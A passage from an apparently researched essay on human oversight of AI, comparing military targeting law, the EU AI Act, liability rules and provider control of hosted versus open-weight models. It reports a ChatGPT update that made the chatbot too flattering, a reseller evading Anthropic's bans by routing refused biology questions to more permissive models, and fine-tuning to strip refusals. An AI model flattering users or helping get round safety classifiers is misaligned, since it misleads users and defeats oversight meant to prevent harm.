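Shany and Shereshevsky find only uncertain support in existing law for a duty of human control, and would prefer a new rule written for the purpose. States had a chance to start negotiating one in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

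The conference instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to the legal news site Jurist, a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterward whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the wording changed overnight. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

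Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States favoured voluntary norms. But the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting, reports that China and Iran were willing to consider a protocol, while Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred something non-binding. It also places Britain, France and Germany in the non-binding group, but reports that European and NATO states were open to a protocol, so the position of those three is unclear.

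Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts' previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). They may now write the instrument itself, which is some progress. But its nature is still undecided, and Russia or the United States can block a binding version in 2028, as they could in 2026.

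The principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions are well established, but states have not agreed how much of the work of applying them a person must do. A civilian regulator therefore has no agreed international rule on human control of weapons to copy.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has gone further and put human oversight of civilian AI into binding law. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The full text appears in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

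- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Suppose a company uses software to rank job applicants. Its recruiter should know, for example, that the software's makers tested it mainly on people with conventional careers, and should be free to interview someone at the bottom of the list. The recruiter doesn't have to approve every ranking. Neither Article 14 nor Directive 3000.09 generally requires a person to approve a system's actions in advance, although Article 14 does require two people to check some biometric identifications.

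The article applies to high-risk systems, which are defined mainly by what they are used for. They include software for hiring, credit scoring, education and access to public services, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so lawmakers gave providers of these models separate duties. Providers must document their models, for example, and those with the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires a person to oversee each conversation.

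A general-purpose model can still become part of a high-risk system. If a company adapts a chatbot to rank job applicants, it takes on the duties of a provider, including those in Article 14. A manager who pastes 50 CVs into an ordinary chatbot and asks for the best five may be in much the same legal position, but probably nobody outside the office will find out. The woman with the bakery was not using a high-risk system, so Article 14 would not have required human oversight of her conversation.

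The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The same model could therefore be subject to Article 14 when an employer in Munich uses it to rank job applicants, but not when an air force uses it to rank targets.

Even the companies the law covers do not yet have to meet its duties for high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

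### What counts as a wrong output

Article 14 gives overseers the power to reject an output but does not tell them which outputs to reject. Deciding this is difficult even for a system with a single purpose. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for work, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. Software that picks exactly the qualified people selects 50% of the men and 20% of the women. To select the same number of people at equal rates, it would have to choose 35 of each, turning away 15 qualified men and accepting 15 unqualified women.

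The recruiter can't say which list is wrong until somebody has decided what fairness means here. Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. They also note that there is no agreed test of whether oversight is "effective". An auditor could check that there is a stop button and a training course, or could test whether the overseer catches planted errors. The second method reveals much more, but it is expensive and has to be repeated for different kinds of work. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

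General-purpose AI makes this harder because the standard changes with the task, and one employee is unlikely to know every standard. In one afternoon, an AI agent at a letting agency might translate a lease, answer a tenant's complaint about mould, rank applicants for a flat and write an advertisement. The translation has to match the original. The answer to the tenant has to be consistent with housing law, and the ranking with discrimination law. Whether the advertisement is wrong to omit the railway line behind the house depends on consumer law and perhaps on the manager's conscience.

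Proportionality is also vague, but military law has the advantage that the reviewer already knows which test to apply. The letting agency could achieve something similar by limiting its agent to those four tasks and writing down what would make each result unacceptable. The provider of a consumer chatbot has no such list. It can write general rules for the model's behaviour, as the big providers do, but those rules are the company's own and it can change them. Many requests to chatbots, such as for a poem or advice about a friend, may have no right answer to compare the output with.

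### Correction and compensation in civilian life

Civilian law can partly make up for this by dealing with mistakes afterwards. In November 2022 a Canadian, Jake Moffatt, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It gave the incorrect answer that customers could claim the discount after the trip. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

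Moffatt won under the law of negligence, which makes people and organisations pay when they fail to take reasonable care and someone they owe that care to suffers a loss. The tribunal could apply this law without a rule about chatbots. The airline was responsible for everything on its website, so the tribunal didn't need to find an employee who had approved the answer.

Product liability goes further, because the injured person has to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states had until that date to write it into national law.

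The new rules have large gaps. They cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of some personal data, but not purely financial losses. The woman could not recover the income she lost when her bakery closed, even if she proved that the chatbot was defective. The rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which may leave someone harmed by a hobbyist's open-weight model with nobody to claim against. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether bad advice from a chatbot is a software defect or just bad information.

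A company can correct many mistakes without going to court, for example by refunding a payment or restoring an account. For decisions like these, a good complaints procedure can be much cheaper than prior approval. Take the company that would need 125 employees to check its agent's 20,000 payments a day. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and everyone affected complains, the company receives 20 complaints a day. Two employees can handle them at half an hour each.

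Suppliers will complain if they are underpaid but may keep quiet if they are overpaid. Complaints also come too late to help someone who has taken a fatal dose of medicine on a chatbot's advice. Where AI could cause that kind of harm, providers and deployers have the same reason as a commander to check beforehand.

### Lawful accidents in war

It seems likely that an outdated database entry led to the strike on the school in Minab. If so, the people who approved the strike may not have committed a war crime, because people who make an honest mistake about a target usually lack the necessary intent. The United States could still owe reparations if its forces failed to take feasible precautions, such as looking at a recent satellite image. But the pupils' parents have almost no way to enforce that obligation, because an international court can't hear a case against the United States without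 its consent.

If a hospital killed a child because it had failed to update a medical record for ten years, the parents could sue the hospital.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that war has a built-in accountability gap. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Crootof pointed out that an autonomous weapon could do something as terrible as a war crime without any person having acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody would be guilty of one. A later article, *War Torts* (2022), extends the argument to war in general. International law provides for reparations only when a state has acted unlawfully, so if a commander obeys all three rules and the strike still kills civilians, no one owes the survivors anything. Crootof proposes making states pay for the civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. The titles refer to torts,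 which are civil wrongs for which the victim can claim compensation.

Some families of those who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, largely because US law bars claims arising from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million voluntarily, without admitting legal liability. Families in less famous cases have seldom had a government able to negotiate for them.

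Crootof's proposal would give states a financial reason to avoid accidents, but it faces serious objections. A rich state might come to treat civilian deaths as an affordable expense. Governments that would not agree in Geneva to the word "negotiate" are also unlikely to accept a duty to pay compensation for lawful attacks.

As long as victims have no such claim, identifying the person responsible matters more in war. Moffatt did not need to know who had configured the chatbot, because Air Canada could pay. In war, the main sanctions are discipline and criminal prosecution, and prosecutors need a particular person who knew or should have known what was happening. The law of command responsibility extends criminal liability to superiors in some cases. If a weapon acts and nobody had the knowledge or intent that a crime requires, the families of those killed may get neither money nor a trial.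 Even when a responsible officer can be named, that does not compensate anyone, so it is a poor substitute for the remedies people have in civilian life.

### When civil claims fail

People harmed by civilian AI can sue, but their claims are often hard to prove, so the option of suing is a weak reason to think civilian AI has less need of identifiable overseers. A job applicant rejected by software may not know that software was involved. A chatbot may give a different answer when a lawyer repeats the question, and the provider may have replaced the model since. The company usually holds the records that would show what happened.

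Causation is harder still to prove when another person's actions came between the mistake and the harm. In the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, the claimants may have to show that OpenAI should have told the police about the attacker's account, that the police would have acted on the report, and that this would have prevented an attack eight months later. OpenAI can reply that the attacker alone decided to shoot.

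The revised EU directive eases some of these problems. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the claim is likely true. But these provisions apply only to product liability. The European Commission proposed similar help for negligence claims over AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

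Civil remedies are therefore fairly strong when a company's chatbot misleads a customer or a commercial product injures somebody, but weak when an unfair rejection goes unexplained or harm builds up over months of conversation. In the weak cases, it helps if the deployer has named an employee to answer for the system and logged the instructions, the output and the model version. The employee may not prevent the mistake, but the person harmed will have someone to question and a record to show a court.

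## Chain of command, training and discipline

A company can make someone responsible for its AI agent with a one-line email. When an army makes a soldier responsible for a weapon, its officers also train the soldier on it, tell them when to fire, watch them use it and can put them on trial for misusing it.

### Turning a principle into conduct

The principle that soldiers must not attack civilians is little help to a private guarding a checkpoint at night when a car fails to slow down. Commanders therefore issue rules of engagement, which are orders about when, where and against whom their troops may use force. Under these rules, the private might have to shine a light at the driver, then fire a warning shot, and fire at the car only if it passes the barrier and appears to be attacking. Such rules can be stricter than the law, as when the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without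 approval even in self-defence.

The private rehearses this sequence many times before going on duty. A sergeant corrects mistakes on the spot, and the unit goes over the night's incidents in the morning. A private who fires too early can face punishment even if the shot hits nobody, because disobeying a lawful order is an offence in itself.

Soldiers also learn on equipment that other people have tested. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) reports that before the US Army adopted its new rifle and machine gun, testers fired more than 1.5 million rounds and ran over 20,000 hours of trials with soldiers. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, points out that a mortar crew doesn't need to understand Newtonian physics. Practice teaches them how the mortar behaves, provided its developers understood how it works. It is harder for developers to understand how a large language model works.

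Armed forces have not finished this work for AI. An article on The Cove describes an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to decide whether to authorise a strike on an AI-derived target. An ally supplied the model, and allied analysts the commander has never met built the case. The commander has to ask a legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, because published Australian doctrine doesn't settle the matter. The article suggests that the operator could read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and the source of its data, with the commander acknowledging each item aloud. Units could also require a second officer to agree to the riskier strikes. The commander would at least learn where the recommendation came from, though reading out the confidence score wouldn't make it more accurate.

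Discipline also depends on what officers expect of themselves. In August 2009 Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, published by West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) recalls immediately telling the commander, "it was my decision and my responsibility". This was fair, because Ramos could have told the platoon to hold their fire.

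### Command responsibility

An officer can also go to prison for crimes that other people committed. Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, sets out what a prosecutor must prove against a military commander:

- The accused was a commander, or in effect acted as one, and the people who committed the crime were subordinates.
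- The accused had effective control over them, meaning a real ability to prevent their crimes or punish them. A general whose troops have stopped obeying orders may not have it.
- The subordinates committed a crime that the court can try, such as a war crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
- The commander knew about the crime or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known".
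- The commander failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent the crime, stop it or refer it to investigators.

The article also covers civilian superiors, such as a minister or the head of a company, but the prosecutor must show that they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A civilian therefore cannot be convicted for careless ignorance, although a military commander can be.

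The last element can be difficult to prove even against a military commander. In 2016 the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how hard it was for a commander in another country to investigate his troops.

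The United States and Israel have not joined the court, but command responsibility is also part of customary law.

### A commander whose targets come from software

In a hypothetical case, a colonel is in charge of 12 analysts who must approve or reject the 200 buildings that software proposes as targets each day. The software labels a house as a weapons store. An analyst approves the strike after a brief look, and it kills the family inside.

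The first two elements are easy to establish. The analysts are the colonel's subordinates, and the colonel can order them to slow down and can remove anyone who refuses. The software can't be the subordinate who committed the crime, because the court can try only human beings.

The case will usually fail on the third element. A war crime normally requires intent and knowledge, and the analyst sincerely believed that the house was a weapons store. Article 32 of the statute excludes liability for a factual mistake if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. If the analyst committed no crime, the colonel can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. Scharf and Bazzy think the deciding question is whether it was reasonable to rely on the software (*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, 2026), but the text of Article 32 does not require the mistake to be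 reasonable.

The colonel would be in much more trouble if the analysts had noticed families living in some of the houses and approved the strikes anyway, because that might count as intentionally attacking civilians. If an analyst had complained in writing, the colonel would have known. Even without a complaint, a court might decide that the colonel should have known, for example because nobody had read the reports on whom the strikes were killing. Scharf and Bazzy note that commanders must seek out reasonably available information, so a colonel can't escape liability by not asking.

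However, to be held responsible, a commander must have known, or had reason to know, about crimes and not just errors. A report that the software is wrong one time in ten is evidence of errors, but lawyers could argue about whether approving a whole list despite knowing that rate amounts to an indiscriminate attack. If the software is opaque, the colonel may also be unable to find out which proposals are suspect.

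Scharf and Bazzy want courts to close this gap by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". The commander's duty to train subordinates would become a duty to make sure the software is properly designed, tested and updated. The duty to prevent crimes would require the commander to monitor the system and be able to halt it. Any punishment would fall on the people responsible for the system, including programmers and procurement officers, who would also count as commanders.

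This list is good guidance for a careful colonel, but it would be hard to adopt as criminal law. Article 22 of the statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. Calling software a subordinate looks very much like an analogy, although Scharf and Bazzy could reply that it changes who is liable, not what counts as a crime. A programmer at a software company also seems to lack effective control, since the programmer can't stop the strike or punish the analyst.

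The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that the accountability gap is special, according to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller. Soldiers without AI also kill civilians by mistake and commit no crime, so Heller thinks that machines raise a new concern only if they widen the gap. They may well widen it, since proposing more targets also means more honest mistakes.

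Ordinary military discipline requires less for a conviction. In the United States, for example, a court martial can convict an officer of neglecting a duty even if nobody committed a war crime. If the colonel had orders to have every house checked against a recent satellite image and let the analysts skip this step, that could be enough. Most errors with AI will probably involve carelessness rather than criminal intent, so ordinary discipline may do more than war crimes law to make officers supervise the software.

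### What an employer can copy

A manager can give staff instructions, supervise them and dismiss those who ignore the instructions. A company's AI policy can work like rules of engagement if it is specific enough. An employee with an angry customer on the line can apply a rule such as "never let the agent promise a refund above £50", but "use AI responsibly" is too vague to help.

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require some of this once the postponed duties for high-risk AI apply. Deployers will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

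Article 4 of the EU AI Act already applies, and it covers even ordinary office chatbots. It concerns AI literacy, roughly the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The original text required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough of it. Since the amendment of July 2026, they have only had to take measures that support its development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomes the change as pragmatic and explains that they don't have to guarantee that any particular employee reaches a certain level. This is a much weaker duty than weapons qualification, where a soldier who fails the test may not use the weapon.

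Employers also have a financial reason to supervise. In most legal systems they must pay for harm that their employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, often even if the employee was breaking company rules. This is stricter than command responsibility in one respect, because taking all reasonable measures gives a commander a complete defence, while an employer usually has to pay anyway. It is also much milder, because the company pays and the manager doesn't go to prison. Product liability may let the company share the bill with someone else.

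The hardest part for an employer is knowing how staff use AI. Soldiers use weapons issued by the military, but an office worker can open a private chatbot on a phone. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including about 32,000 workers, between November 2024 and January 2025. Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own. Two-thirds (66%) had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI. Only 47% had received any training in AI.

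These figures are nearly two years old, and many more people now use AI at work. They are also self-reported, so the true rate of rule-breaking could be higher. But they don't measure how serious the unchecked work was, and it is sensible for an employee not to check something as minor as an AI-written lunch invitation.

A private user has almost none of this structure. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so nobody had a duty to train the woman with the bakery. She had no manager who could tell her to get a second opinion before ending the partnership. A provider can write terms of use and, unless the user runs an open-weight model at home, close accounts. These powers may deter misuse, but they don't help a well-behaved user who trusts the chatbot too much.

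### What a little training does

An experiment on trust in AI gives some reason to doubt that a short course, the obvious way to comply with Article 4, would help.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden military aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

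People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after a suggestion from the AI. The estimate was 25% for people with moderate knowledge and experience, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If so, an hour's training could make employees more willing to follow AI without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

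But Horowitz and Kahn didn't give anyone AI training in the experiment. They compared people who already differed in what they had read, used and studied, and who probably differed in other ways too. The percentages also include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher figure isn't necessarily worse. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

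The participants were also members of the public, not soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect military personnel to perform such a simple task differently, but their later research suggests that they do. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

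On the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Only about half of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so in the rounds where it was wrong, both groups were misled at about twice these rates. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). For the public, the two figures were almost the same.

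Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice from the AI about as often as the public did, in 44.4% of rounds against 45.1%. This finding is less convincing, because if about half of the suggestions were correct, both groups must have rejected roughly nine in ten of the correct ones. The figure probably includes many people whose first answer was already right and who kept it.

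Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove military training caused the cadets' better results. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public. The cadets also identified 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, against 52% for the public, although they still did better on the test after the researchers adjusted for this. They had spent years in military education, so their results are weak evidence of what an employee would learn in an afternoon.

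The cadets' response to testing may be the most useful finding for an employer. A course that taught staff to ask how well a system has performed on their task would probably help them more than a lecture on neural networks, but the employer would need to be able to answer the question.

### Blame without control

Training can't do much for an overseer who has no power to act on it. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the operator shields the technology and the organisation behind it, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

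DiNapoli applies the idea to the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait in August 2017, killing ten sailors. A Navy investigation blamed the crew's complacency, overconfidence and poor knowledge of their equipment. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but he later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of dereliction of duty. It also charged the chief petty officer responsible for training on the navigation system.

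The National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents, found a further cause in the ship's fairly new touch-screen steering system. In the mode the crew were using, one control station could take over the steering from another without anyone at the second station agreeing. This happened by accident shortly before the collision, and the crew became confused about who was steering. The board concluded that the design had made their errors more likely. According to ProPublica, a news organisation cited by DiNapoli, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences. It wasn't absurd to punish the crew, who had made real mistakes, but punishing them could not correct the design.

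*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives a civilian example. A forklift driver has learned to use a vehicle whose AI system should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, and the system doesn't recognise a person and doesn't brake. Without a record of why it failed, the driver can't show that the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that those who design, make and deploy the technology should be accountable, not the worker. They also point out that the 2026 amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into separate machinery law.

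An organisation can create a crumple zone simply by naming a responsible person. For example, a benefits office might appoint a caseworker to oversee software that rejects applications. She must sign every rejection and has three minutes for each. She can't see why the software reached its decision, and she needs her manager's permission to overturn more than five a week. If newspapers discover that the office has wrongly refused thousands of people, it can produce her signature on every letter. Without those signatures, investigators would have started with whoever limited how many rejections she could overturn.

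Article 26 addresses this problem in law by requiring overseers to have authority and support as well as competence. An inspector could check whether they have them in practice by asking whether the caseworker has ever stopped the software and, if so, what happened to her.

For armed forces, DiNapoli assigns responsibility to everyone who had control of the weapon. People can control a weapon by designing and testing, operating or supervising it, and less control at one stage requires more at another. In DiNapoli's example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat within a small area, and the drone hits a civilian. If several men there were wearing blue hats, the order was too broad, and the main responsibility lies with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the main responsibility may lie with those who designed and tested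 the drone.

This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, but the McCain case suggests that armed forces don't always follow it. They have practical reasons not to. A court martial can try a sailor far more easily than a software company's engineers, and the officer who accepted a faulty system may have retired by the time it fails. Dividing responsibility among 50 people can also make each person's share too small to worry them.

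The strike on the school in Minab is a chance to see what the US military does in practice. An inquiry that followed DiNapoli's approach would establish who approved the strike, who should have updated the target database, who cut the staff responsible for protecting civilians, and who decided how many targets the analysts had to process in a day. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public can't tell whether investigators asked these questions.

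## Who owns the system and who can withdraw it

After the strike on the school in Minab, the US military changed how Maven checks targets. It could do this because it decides what software its analysts use. A general-purpose model can have hundreds of millions of users who share no employer or government. Whether anyone can change or withdraw it depends mostly on whose computers it runs on.

### What a state's control of weapons makes possible

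In November 2023 an Osprey, a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, crashed off Japan and killed all eight US airmen on board. A week later the US armed forces grounded all of their several hundred Ospreys, which they could do without the agreement of any pilot or squadron, and kept them grounded for three months.

An order to stop using a weapon works partly because the state knows who has its weapons. Every aircraft belongs to a unit and every rifle has a serial number, so when engineers find a fault, somebody can warn the people affected and check that they have stopped using the weapon. The state is also the main buyer and decides who else may buy, so it can set requirements, such as the realistic testing in Directive 3000.09, before it pays.

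Soldiers also need permission to use a weapon, and they don't have it for uses that nobody has considered. If officials approve an autonomous weapon for attacking tanks, a lieutenant can't start using it on lorries just because it turns out to work on them.

A state loses these powers when it loses possession of a weapon. The Taliban took over large stocks of American equipment when the Afghan government collapsed in 2021, and Washington could not recall it. A state may also fail to use the powers it has. The entry for the school in Minab was probably wrong for roughly ten years in a target database that the US military controlled throughout.

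### What a provider can do with a hosted model

Private companies make most general-purpose AI and sell it in many countries at once. Their customers may do anything that the law and the provider's terms don't forbid. It would be hard to permit only approved uses instead, because nobody could list every acceptable use of a chatbot in advance. But if nobody foresaw a harmful use, people can continue it until the provider notices.

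A provider has some of an army's powers if it hosts the model, which means running it on computers the provider owns or rents and giving users access over the internet. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, uses these powers. Its terms prohibit weapons design, and it doesn't offer its service in some countries, including Russia and China. Classifiers check requests and can block them. Investigators look into suspicious accounts and ban those that break the rules. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this count leaves out any offenders it missed.

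The provider can also withdraw a model from all its users. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to ChatGPT within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. Users didn't have to install anything or know about the fault. An army would struggle to replace a faulty part in every aircraft that quickly.

Suspending a user is less reliable, partly because a provider can't suspend anyone from its competitors' services. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that resold access to Claude to scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer also changed the software so that biology questions Claude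 would refuse went to more permissive models.

A ban also can't undo work the user has already finished. Another banned customer had used Claude to help design a surveillance platform that could identify people by their voices. The platform runs on its owner's computers with a local language model, and Anthropic acknowledges that banning the account did not affect it.

### What nobody can do with published weights

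A provider loses nearly all these powers once it publishes a model's weights. Alibaba's Qwen models are the most popular open-weight family. People downloaded them 2.045 billion times in 2026 from Hugging Face, the leading model-sharing website, according to the site's August report (cited in The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*). Fortune (2026) reported 418 million downloads for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's.

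Alibaba itself claims more than 3 billion downloads. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) says the larger figure is cumulative and includes other platforms, such as China's ModelScope. Neither number is a count of users, because a company's servers may download the same model many times. Open models account for 20% of AI usage by volume of text but only 4% of revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

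If Alibaba discovered a dangerous fault in one of these models, it could delete the files from its own page and publish a corrected version. But it couldn't make anyone install that version, and it doesn't know who has the old one. If 100,000 people had copies and 99% of them obeyed a request to delete the model, 1,000 copies would remain, and anyone could duplicate those. Correcting the original also wouldn't fix the modified versions of Qwen that other people have made. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face counts 151,448 of these, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

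The publisher's terms are hard to enforce. A licence may forbid military use, but the publisher would have to find out who was breaking it before it could sue. Users can also train the model further to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to withdraw or recall it. A provider that hosts its model could comply within hours, but one that has released the weights could only stop distributing new copies.

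Users have good reasons to want a model that nobody can take away. Hugging Face (2026) points out that governments can run open-weight models on domestic hardware and depend less on foreign-controlled cloud services. A hospital with its own copy doesn't have to worry that the provider will go bankrupt, raise its prices or fall out with the government, as one did in the United States in February 2026.

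### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This history comes from the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by a federal court in one of the two lawsuits that followed. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.)

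In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. Anthropic was also concerned that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

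Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate government systems, and expel it. Hegseth also warned that he might instead treat Anthropic's services as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions.

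Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

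The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude within four days. On 2 March, after the order, the health department told staff to work out what depended on the model and what could replace it. The Pentagon gave its own units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained vital AI technology during a war.

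The Northern District of California ruled first, on 27 August, largely in Anthropic's favour. Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising its views on AI, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The court ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. It was hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, because the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract the day after signing the designation, and an under secretary wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

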